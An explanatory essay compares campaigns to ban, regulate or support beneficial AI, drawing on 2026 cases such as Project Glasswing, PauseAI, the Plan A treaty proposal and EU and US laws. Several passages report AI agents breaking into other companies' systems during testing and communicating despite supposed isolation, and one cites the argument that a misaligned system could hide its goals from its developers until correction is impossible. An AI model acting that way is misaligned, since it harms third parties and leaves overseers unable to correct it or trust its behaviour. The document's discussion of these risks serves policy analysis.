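# Supporting beneficial AI instead of banning or controlling it: the movements and the case for each strategy

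## What does it mean to ban, control or support AI?

People who want artificial intelligence (AI) to turn out well disagree about what to campaign for. Some want governments to forbid the most advanced systems. Some expect companies to build those systems anyway and want binding rules on how they do it. Others choose particular uses and technologies that they think will do good, and try to get people to build, fund, buy and demand those first. Each approach has attracted movements, which here means people and organisations acting together over time for a shared public aim, with or without common leadership.

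As of December 2026, the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier AI, write most of the code at leading AI companies and can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) from Anthropic and OpenAI, two leading developers, broke into other companies' systems, and both developers paused some training, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). People disagree about the direction of AI because the same skill can be used to repair a hospital's network or take it down, and because the people who profit from a new model are often not the people it would harm.

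### What each strategy asks for

The *prohibition strategy* means campaigning to stop anyone from building a certain kind of AI, either permanently or until stated conditions are met. The target is often superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks.

The *control strategy* lets companies build AI under binding rules, such as testing, liability for harm, outside oversight and a power to halt a system. "Control" here means governance, not the technical methods of containing a model that some researchers also call "control".

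The *support strategy* changes what people build and use by funding, building, buying, praising or demanding beneficial AI, without forbidding the rest.

| Strategy | Whom campaigners mainly address | What would count as success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibition | Legislatures and treaty negotiators, with voters as the way to reach them | No developer in any country trains the forbidden kind of system |
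| Control | Legislatures and regulators, who then bind the companies | Developers meet the limits, and someone outside the company can stop a model that fails |
| Support | Funders, engineers, companies, buyers and users, plus legislatures where they hold the budget | The beneficial technology arrives earlier, or reaches more people, than it would have without the campaign |

A single capable developer can defeat a ban by ignoring it, while a rule that works in only one country may still do some good there. Support can succeed a little at a time, but its successes are the hardest to prove because they must be compared with what would have happened if nobody had campaigned.

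### One example: AI that finds weaknesses in software

Large programs contain mistakes, and some let an outsider steal data or take over the machine. For a long time, finding them took rare expertise, which gave users some protection. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) introduced a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all without human steering. One flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem.

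Anthropic attributes the model's hacking abilities to its general skill at coding and reasoning, so there is probably no separate hacking component that a law could forbid. A ban would have to cover the training of general-purpose models, and any model skilled enough to help defenders could also help attackers.

PauseAI, a campaign group with local chapters in many places, wants the ban. Its *Anthropic has just built an AI that could take down the internet* mainly calls for a pause on developing the next generation of models until researchers have solved alignment (the problem of making AI systems act in accordance with human interests) and governments have oversight in place. Rules on deployment alone would not satisfy the group, because it regards a model like Mythos as a hazard from the moment it exists. Someone may steal it, a less careful rival may match it, and its developer will use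 it to build a more powerful successor. PauseAI pointed out that Anthropic had accidentally released part of its coding assistant's source code just weeks earlier. But a ban also has a drawback here. The OpenBSD flaw existed long before the model did, and without such models human attackers can still look for similar flaws, while defenders are less likely to find them first.

Under a control strategy, Anthropic could train the model, but the law would set conditions on its release. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that vary in strictness. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on independent verification organisations and sets no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion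 draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before deployment, let the Commerce Secretary block a release, and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under the SAFE AI Act, a model like Mythos would reach the public only after evaluators had measured how well it breaks into systems and judged its safeguards adequate. Hashim and colleagues consider this the strongest of the three proposals, but they see its biggest problem as the 18-month wait before most of its measures would start. Anthropic had already warned in April that abilities like those of Mythos would soon spread.

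Project Glasswing took the support approach by giving defenders the model first. Anthropic gave early access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It also committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Anthropic hoped defenders would repair the most important software before attackers got comparable models.

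The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gives the first results. Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, and Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the Firefox browser. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse and which volunteers often maintain. Of the 1,752 serious-looking findings that reviewers checked, about 91 percent were real flaws. Repair was much slower. Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75 of them, and some maintainers asked the company to slow down. The count of 75 is low partly because it came early in the usual 90-day window for fixes and omits some patches that maintainers made without announcing them. But Anthropic conceded that it was adding to the work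 of people who were already overloaded. In *Expanding Project Glasswing*, the company promised to shift its help steadily from finding flaws to disclosing and fixing them.

PauseAI calls the project damage control for a crisis that Anthropic made. The group argues that many industrial and embedded systems may never get a patch, and that organisations left out of the project can only hope for the best. Readers of its post disagreed. One compared Anthropic to a locksmith who makes a master key for every front door and then offers to change everyone's locks. Another replied that OpenAI or some other competitor would have built the same thing within months, so a head start for defenders prevents a lot of damage. That reply depends on competitors having been that close, and PauseAI's own post warns that OpenAI's next model could soon have similar capabilities. If so, a pause by Anthropic alone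 would have achieved little, but PauseAI wants a pause that binds every developer.

### Where the lines blur

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 2, includes several kinds of support. It directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, to form a clearinghouse that coordinates finding and patching flaws, and to look for grant money for people developing AI that detects vulnerabilities. These are all government interventions, so supporting good AI is different from leaving the market alone. A subsidy, for example, uses public money to favour one technology over its alternatives.

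The order also invites developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before any trusted partner gets them. This part is voluntary, and a clause states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence. Ten days later, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. The Brennan Center (2026) described this as a ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the publicly accessible version of Mythos 5. But in practice the public lost access to the models altogether, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026). Two weeks after the controls were applied, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, at the government's request. The administration did not clear a broad release until July.

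Two think tanks on opposite sides of American politics, the progressive Center for American Progress and the Foundation for American Innovation (*What Should Be Done*, 2026), concluded that the scheme is voluntary in name only. Officials finalised the tests in early August (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*), but the administration had not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

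The distinction between banning and controlling AI is also unclear. The best-known call for a ban, the statement in the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, would prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. To a company, a strict enough licensing law might look much like this conditional ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits launched at the United Nations in September 2025, uses the language of prohibition throughout, but one of its examples is a ban on the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure. That amounts to a condition on release, and the organisers expect governments to enforce their red lines with licences, audits and penalties. Some controls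 may also work as bans. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Department's AI testing centre cap how fast a developer's models gain capabilities, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

Many groups and people combine strategies. PauseAI signed the red lines call, as did Anthropic's chief information security officer and OpenAI's chief scientist. When the Future of Life Institute announced its call for a ban, it also expressed hope that AI tools would fuel a "pro-human AI renaissance". In October 2026, Anthropic sorted security professionals into three tiers of access, so its programme for helping defenders now also involves control, though by a private company.

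### Why support is still a separate strategy

Although the strategies overlap, support works by a different mechanism. A ban or a binding rule takes an option away, so a developer who disagrees may no longer train the model, or may no longer release it untested. Support leaves every option open but changes how attractive they are relative to one another. Anthropic's credits, for example, made it cheaper for an organisation to scan its own code, but a rival developer remained as free as before to release a dangerous model to everyone.

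One way to classify a mixed case is to ask what happens to a developer who refuses. The policy is support if the developer only misses out on money, customers or praise, and control if the developer loses the right to sell the product, whatever the policy is called. By this test, the grants in Trump's order are support, while the arrangement for early government access looks like control from about June 12 onward. The test is less reliable when one buyer dominates a market, because a government that buys most of a product can ruin a company by buying elsewhere.

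Support therefore needs no permission from the people whose plans it competes with, and a single funder can start immediately. But it cannot stop anyone who is set on the harmful option, so it will not be enough if one reckless release can cause a catastrophe. By making good options more attractive, it may greatly reduce harm that comes from what most companies do most of the time.

Beneficial AI can need support even when people want it, because companies may earn more from harmful systems. *Aligned with Whom* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) gives the example of a developer who builds a recommendation system to keep a social network's users as engaged as possible. The system succeeds, but it also makes political polarisation much worse, and the developer carries on after finding this out. Polarisation is here an *externality*, a cost or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than those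 who make it. The network earns money from engagement and pays nothing for the polarisation, so it has little reason to switch to a less polarising system. Economists call this a *market failure*, meaning that ordinary buying and selling leaves society worse off than it could be.

A ban would outlaw such recommenders. Control might require the network to test for polarisation or pay for the polarisation it causes. Support would mean funding or promoting a better recommender while the old one stayed on the market.

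Externalities can also be good, and the market then supplies too little of what produces them. *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* (Nielsen, 2023) observes that safety and security are often undersupplied public goods, meaning things that benefit people whether or not they paid. Open-source software is an example, since a volunteer who repairs a widely used program protects many strangers and may earn nothing for it. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for business customers, users patched more than 2,100 flaws with it, compared with the 75 serious flaws patched in open-source projects. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because they cover different kinds of flaw and open-source fixes go through a slower disclosure process. But Anthropic attributes much of the gap to businesses fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually wait for volunteers.

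Buterin, the technologist whose essay Nielsen was discussing, argued that maximising profit will not by itself lead to the right technologies, but Nielsen noted that he did not say which changes to markets would. Advocates of support have at least four programmes. Supporters of general acceleration, among them the effective accelerationists (e/acc), think technological progress does so much good overall that all of it, including AI, should go as fast as possible. Supporters of protective technology, such as Buterin with his programme d/acc, want to speed up tools that reduce risk relative to tools that increase it. Others want to steer AI toward helping workers, with systems that make human skill more valuable, above all by creating new tasks for people. Supporters of public AI want governments or non-profits to provide models, data or computing power for general benefit.

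## Why do some movements want advanced AI banned or halted?

Support cannot stop a developer who is set on building superintelligence, and people who campaign for a ban think a single such developer could do irreversible harm. Their argument has four premises:

1. Superintelligence could cause a loss that nobody can reverse, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.
2. Nobody can yet show that a superintelligence would be safe.
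3. If the first one turns out to be unsafe, there may be no second try.
4. Nobody should impose such a risk on everyone else without showing that it is acceptably small.

They conclude that nobody should build superintelligence until someone can show that it is safe.

The argument for a ban can hold even if catastrophe is unlikely, as long as the risk outweighs the benefits. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million can accept most of the reasoning and still see no need for a ban.

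The claim that there may be no second try conflicts with how engineers usually make things safe, which is to let early versions fail and then fix them. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher at the forecasting group AI Futures Project, was asked why developers could not just learn from incidents such as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He answered that some failures may stay hidden until it is too late. A very capable system with the wrong goals might realise that its developers would correct it, and conceal those goals until it no longer had to. Tests would then miss the hidden goals, even though they caught mistakes the system made openly. This argument is plausible, but it concerns systems that nobody has built yet.

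The premises concern superintelligence, but many campaigners want AI development to stop before it reaches that point. The Future of Life Institute's *Our Position on AI* (2024) supports a moratorium on superintelligence of at least 15 years and also a pause on frontier AI experiments, on the grounds that developers cannot predict the abilities and risks of the next generation of models before training it. A law that applied only to superintelligence might therefore take effect after someone had already built it.

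### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known version of the demand is the one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025. The prohibition it proposes could be lifted only with both strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus on safety and control, so the public could keep the ban in place even after scientists were satisfied.

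The sentence leaves open who would judge the consensus, how anyone would measure buy-in and who would enforce the ban. The definition of superintelligence also varies. The statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks, while in the Future of Life Institute's press release it only has to outperform all humans at most of them. A fast-improving model could meet the looser definition well before the stricter one. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed, said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. But Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts want to ban superintelligence.

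This vagueness probably helped the statement spread. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed Steve Bannon, the right-wing broadcaster, alongside Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser, also signed. By July 2026 the statement had 71,390 signatures, 5,000 of them from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were not among the signatories at launch, according to Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition*.

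Campaigners also prefer a ban for strategic reasons, because people can easily understand and repeat it. PauseAI argues that a movement needs one clear demand and cannot rally behind a carefully hedged list of policies. Polling only partly supports this. In a US survey that the Future of Life Institute released with the statement, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, but 73 percent supported robust regulation. Only 5 percent favoured the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark took this to mean that 95 percent of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, which is a broader claim than the survey question supports.

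Open letters have not stopped AI developers so far. More than 30,000 people signed the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, but companies kept training larger models. The institute credits the letter with starting conversations about regulation around the world.

### PauseAI and the missing constituency

PauseAI wants to turn public worry into pressure on politicians. It wants a binding treaty to secure the pause, with verification and a standing body to enforce it. The group sees the pause as a way to prevent catastrophe and would switch to a better approach if it found one.

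PauseAI attributes politicians' inaction on AI risk to their incentives. When it held a conference at the European Parliament in February 2026, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the parliament, agreed with its position but asked for more public support. In PauseAI's account, a politician who acts on AI risk uses up political capital and annoys an industry that her own government may be trying to attract. She gets nothing in return from worried voters who never write to her, and if she turns out to be wrong, she takes the blame alone. PauseAI concludes that expert briefings are not enough and that politicians need an organised constituency, meaning voters they can see and count who will remember the issue at the next election.

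The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 fit this account poorly, because no mass movement had demanded them. PauseAI concedes that governments sometimes act without an organised public. It maintains that a lasting international pause is different, because it would have to constrain a powerful industry for years, and another leader can reverse a sudden decision just as quickly.

PauseAI began in 2023 as an online chat server, and a handful of people came to its first protest. By mid-2026 it had a presence in more than 15 countries and thousands of supporters and volunteers, on a total budget of less than $600,000 since its founding. It had warned that its money would run out in October, though a donation was expected to add about two months.

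PauseAI is very active for its budget, but its results are modest. About 300 people joined a London march in February 2026 that it organised with other groups and calls the largest AI safety protest to date. PauseAI reported that at an assembly afterwards, people who had come because of AI's present harms settled on the demand for a pause by themselves. One participant disputed this, saying the organisers had agreed on the demand beforehand and the tables had simply listed their concerns. PauseAI's British chapter had more success when it got 60 policymakers to sign a letter to Google DeepMind, which had not given the UK's AI Security Institute access to a model before release. Google gave the institute early access to a later model a couple of months after the letter, although it may have planned to do so anyway.

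No government has adopted the pause that PauseAI wants. The PauseAI federation is weakest in the two countries that build most frontier AI, because it has no organised presence in China and PauseAI US is a separate organisation with its own leadership. The federation's volunteers respond that countries with ties to both China and the US, such as Australia, can press them to negotiate.

### Could anyone enforce a ban across borders?

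A treaty will not last if each side suspects the other of breaking it. Supporters think they can solve this problem by monitoring computing hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that inspectors can measure computing power, and that only a few companies have enough to train frontier models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would cap the number of calculations in a training run, track AI chips and restrict dangerous research, while keeping current safe applications available.

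In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, which contains a far more detailed plan. The group describes this scenario, called Plan A, as a recommendation and not a prediction. *A Short Summary of AI 2040* describes how the United States and China declare their computing facilities and temporarily stop all new training. After long negotiations, training resumes under joint rules, and companies must publish their methods but not the trained models. In the mid-2030s both countries stop again, at AI roughly as capable as the best human experts, and use it to work on alignment. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 in the scenario, but the countries could extend the pause indefinitely if they had not solved alignment by then.

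Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains how verification would work. The two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because few firms design them and few factories can make them. They would then search for existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would help locate many of the others, so the project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent. The governments would move these chips to licensed sites, where each side's auditors could confirm that monitoring equipment was installed and working.

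Inspectors could count chips and install cameras immediately if governments let them into data centres, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). The monitoring equipment would take another year or two to develop. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that the initial hardware would cost less than ten billion dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre.

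If a cheating government hid the remaining 1.5 percent, the declared chips would still outnumber the hidden ones by about 65 to 1. The project calculates that a secret programme of this size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. But the team's intuitions differed, and *Additional Research for Plan A* acknowledges substantial uncertainty. Better algorithms could also make the hidden chips more dangerous. One reader of the plan's announcement argued that researchers might publish a method efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, and wanted legal limits on sharing such ideas. An author replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

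The politics of an international AI agreement may be harder than the verification technology. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that monitoring can reveal a violation but cannot give either country a reason to stay in the deal. Plan A attracts China by giving it access to American research and time to catch up, and Friedman expects Washington to reject those terms. He adds that the project's own assessment lists core verification work as not started or not on track, and puts the chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent.

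Plan A's proponents mostly share this worry. In *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, one of them calls the breakdown of the deal a bigger and more underrated risk than secret projects. This is also why they prefer Plan A to a complete stop, which they call Plan S. They expect a stop to collapse within about a decade, as arms treaties often do, and want to make progress on safety before then. Plan A would therefore put China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the rival could easily seize them, and have them destroyed if the deal fails. Friedman objects that such exposed sites would tempt each side to strike first in a crisis. The proponents put the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5 to 20 percent in the interview, and at 3 to 15 percent in the figures Friedman cites.

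### Would a ban reward whoever ignores it?

A ban could leave the most dangerous technology to reckless developers if only the careful ones stop. PauseAI answers that its treaty would bind every country. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, because Chinese progress depends largely on American progress and would slow down too. That reasoning holds only while the United States leads and Chinese developers keep learning from it.

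Kokotajlo also doubts that winning the race is worth much. Nuclear weapons generally don't turn on the country that owns them, but he thinks that AI systems, under current conditions, more likely than not would. A government that shares his view has less reason to cheat on an agreement, since it would expect cheating to end in disaster for itself. But a government that trusts its engineers to control AI will still want to win. Friedman points out that Chinese leaders could understand the danger and still prefer AI under their own control to an agreement that opens sensitive research to foreigners.

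Secret military work is a harder case for a ban because governments already hide much of it. Some critics fear that banning commercial development would move the most advanced work into defence laboratories, where outside safety researchers could not see it. Supporters reply that researchers make slower progress when they cannot publish or build on one another's results. Both could be right, in which case a ban would slow development but make the remaining work harder to monitor.

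### What would people give up?

The Future of Life Institute holds that most of what people want from AI, including medical advances, scientific breakthroughs and personal tutoring, does not require superintelligence. Kokotajlo estimates that even if AI stayed at its July 2026 abilities, society would change as much over 20 years as it did with the internet.

Past progress shows how hard it is to know in advance what benefits a halt would prevent. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten argued that if governments had slowed AI a decade ago, there would be no AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins and has greatly helped biomedical research. Another replied that a ban on superintelligence need not affect AlphaFold, which is a narrow tool. The first commenter doubted that a real ban would have been so precise, because AlphaFold relies on the same kind of neural networks as the systems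 campaigners fear. The benefits lost to a ban therefore depend heavily on where lawmakers draw the line, and a ban on all large training runs would block useful models along with dangerous ones.

Delay also leaves people exposed to dangers that AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten acknowledges this and concludes that a pause should last decades at most. It also predicts that Plan A's slower path would bring faster economic growth than most critics of a slowdown imagine. But if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology, a slowdown would postpone its benefits without preventing a catastrophe. Enforcing a slowdown would also give officials the power to decide who may use advanced chips, and they could abuse it.

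A pause would do real harm, mostly by delaying benefits, but the loss that campaigners fear is permanent. That difference is a good reason to accept the harm if the risk is substantial, but a much weaker one if the risk is remote or the pause is likely to fail anyway.

Some supporters use the pause as a baseline, arguing that any alternative should work better than pausing and have no greater drawbacks. They also want governments to develop the ability to pause as a fallback. Astral Codex Ten similarly presents Plan A as a minimum standard, so that voters can ask whether a politician's proposal would lead to an outcome as good. Such comparisons are fair only if they include the pause's own flaws, because an ideal treaty that everyone obeys will be better than almost any real policy. Kokotajlo, for example, estimates a roughly 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if the world adopts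 Plan A.

### Should campaigners wait for accidents or unemployment?

According to Sterri and Skjelbred in *Automation and Its Discontents*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that it may take an accident to persuade governments to agree to a ban. They think safety work that prevents small accidents may make the public complacent and a ban less likely, so it might be better to let some accidents happen and use them as "warning shots" to win support for banning dangerous research.

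Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that this is permissible, because it means accepting a higher chance of serious harm to people now for the sake of a ban that may never come and may not be necessary. They also doubt that it would work. Companies can present a small accident as a glitch they have fixed, and a huge one may come too late. There may also be no warning, because the most dangerous systems may behave well until they are powerful enough not to need to. The break-ins of summer 2026 are partly consistent with this, since they led to lawsuits and temporary pauses in training but not to a ban.

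Sterri and Skjelbred would instead build support on unrest about automation. If AI replaced workers quickly in many countries, unions and small businesses might join forces to demand an international ban on frontier research. The change would have to be sudden, because when jobs disappear gradually, workers tend to blame themselves and governments can calm them with small concessions. In the short run, this strategy might mean supporting faster automation and opposing policies that soften its effects, such as labour protections or a universal basic income.

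The authors admit that their strategy is ethically dubious. They defend it as less bad than allowing accidents, because society generally lets firms replace workers with machines, partly in the belief that almost everyone benefits in the long run. This defence seems to overlook intent. A firm that automates to cut costs is not trying to make its former workers suffer, whereas a campaigner who opposes unemployment relief to make people angry is using their suffering as a tool.

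Mass unemployment could also backfire by producing an authoritarian government that refuses to cooperate abroad, or by increasing the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI. Dangerous systems might arrive before the job losses, though Sterri and Skjelbred think this less likely because investors will want to see profitable products before they pay for more powerful models. But they concede that workers will not trust campaigners who did nothing to protect their jobs. The strategy would need one group to speed up automation while another organised the backlash, and it might collapse if the public found out.

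Campaigners can prepare for a crisis without wanting one. PauseAI trains volunteers to respond quickly when an event suddenly makes a pause politically possible. This avoids the ethical objection, since nobody has to allow an accident or block help for the unemployed, but it leaves the timing to chance.

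## Why do others want AI controlled by rules and oversight?

Unlike a pause, binding rules for frontier AI are already in force in the European Union (EU) and California, and New York and Illinois will follow in 2027. A legislature can pass such rules without waiting for the United States and China to agree, which is one reason many people who worry about AI campaign for control instead of a ban.

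Control also preserves most of AI's benefits. Doctors and programmers can keep using a model while officials examine it, and a regulator who finds a problem can act against that model without stopping a field of research.

Another argument for rules is that lawmakers can tighten them as they learn more. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that do not work, while those who wait leave people exposed. It recommends starting with rules that generate evidence, such as duties to disclose safety practices and report accidents. This approach assumes that society can recover from the first serious failures, and campaigners for a ban doubt that it always could.

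### Testing and incident reports

The EU's AI Act gives regulators the most power. It puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk", which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines by a model's reach or its possible effects on health, safety, rights or society as a whole. Oversight of such a model works roughly like this:

1. The company notifies the European Commission, tests the model itself, and assesses and reduces the risks.
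2. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents. If these do not settle whether the company is complying, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is one possible trigger.
3. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code, under the European Commission's *Article 92*.
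4. If the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern, the Commission can tell the company to reduce the risk.
5. A company that refuses access or breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), they apply to any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever it is based, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence. The Act does not require companies to get official approval before each release.

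California relies more on the companies. Its law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law sets no fixed testing regime, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. A company can therefore choose an easy test, though it must do so publicly. The state's attorney general can seek penalties from developers that do not comply.

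Incident reporting is meant to cover what testing misses. The developer must act first, by telling a public office when something has gone seriously wrong. The deadlines and fines vary:

| Law | Status in December 2026 | Time to report a serious incident | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | In force | "Without undue delay" | €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover |
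| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 15 days | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

New York opened its registration portal in November, and its attorney general has set up an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A first fine would be at most 0.2 percent of such a company's annual revenue. The American fines are probably too small to deter anyone by themselves, and the laws depend more on publicity and the threat of stricter rules.

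Reporting duties also fail if the company keeps quiet, so lawmakers have tried to give other people ways to report problems. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains. The EU has a confidential tool for whistleblowers and another that lets anyone complain to the AI Office.

### Making developers pay for harm

Liability is the most direct way to make whoever creates a risk bear its cost. The person harmed, or sometimes a public prosecutor, takes the developer to court, and the penalty is usually compensation. Under *negligence* rules, the claimant must prove the developer was careless. Under *strict liability*, the developer pays even if it was careful, which gives it a reason to look for precautions that no regulator has thought of.

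According to Fisher Phillips, SB 1047 would have imposed strict liability on frontier AI developers in California, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Its replacement, SB 53, does not impose strict liability, so people in California must mostly rely on ordinary law. The state is now testing the reach of that law in court. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026) reported a lawsuit alleging that the July break-in at Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

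The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, due to apply from December 9, 2026, treats software as a product. People injured by defective AI will be able to claim compensation without proving negligence. But only individuals can claim under the directive, so it would not help a company if an AI agent broke into its systems.

Liability works badly for the largest harms. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $100 million but has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $500 million, so a company that had to pay in full would not release the model. But a company that owns only $5 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected cost is $50 million and it can expect to profit from the release. Compulsory insurance could narrow this gap, but nobody can collect damages after a catastrophe that destroys the courts. This may be why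 some supporters of liability also want a way to slow or stop AI development. Buterin, for example, has also proposed a way to pause AI hardware.

### Red lines and the power to halt

A red line is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever safeguards they offer. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and "nudification" apps, which make fake sexual images of real people. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025, and the ban on nudification apps took effect in December 2026. Regulators can act when someone sells or uses a forbidden system, and the highest fine is €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover.

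All nine prohibitions cover uses or products that an outsider has some chance of noticing. None limits capability, so the Act does not forbid training a model that is too powerful to control. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* proposes that governments agree on limits to capability, which are more ambitious and would be harder to police because training happens inside a company.

The power to halt a system raises a similar problem. Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate", and a company that ignores the request faces a fine. The AI Office can first talk to the company, and the Commission can make any promises the company offers binding. A withdrawal removes the model from the European market, but it does not stop the company from using the model in its own laboratory abroad, or retrieve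 copies of an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run) that people already have.

American states have not gone as far. SB 53 does not require the "kill switch" that SB 1047 would have required. New York Governor Kathy Hochul has suggested that her state could require one (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*).

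OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. The company introduced this and other safeguards after a research model gained limited internet access in September. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. Because OpenAI runs the halt system itself, people outside the company still depend on its judgment about when to use it.

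### What oversight caught and missed in 2026

The break-ins by AI models in summer 2026 were a hard test for these instruments. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies* (2026) reported break-ins by Meta and Google models, after earlier ones by OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The harm happened during testing, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would have come too late. A rule that only required more testing might have increased the danger unless it also covered how developers isolate the models they test.

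Regulators did poorly at finding out about the Hugging Face break-in. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reported that California decided the break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The law counted a loss of control over a model as a critical incident only if it killed or injured someone. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reported that Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company's blog post. The EU's enforcement powers began only the following month.

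Other kinds of oversight worked better. British government testers reported one incident involving an Anthropic model, and Anthropic disclosed four more in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator, examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in and found that many had been communicating with one another although they were supposed to be isolated. That finding is useful for preventing a repeat, but METR could investigate only after the agents had got out.

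OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the company asked the state to strengthen it after the break-in. Supporters of control see this as how rules are supposed to improve. An obvious fix would be to require a report whenever a model enters someone else's system without permission, even if nobody gets hurt.

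Researchers cannot yet test for everything that matters, and better reporting would not change that. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, warned in November that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). If so, a model could pass every available test and still be dangerous. This strengthens both the case for halt powers and PauseAI's case for stopping sooner.

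### From national laws to shared limits

A developer can escape a national rule by keeping its most dangerous work in another country. Governments have started looking for common standards, but so far they have only made promises that are not legally binding.

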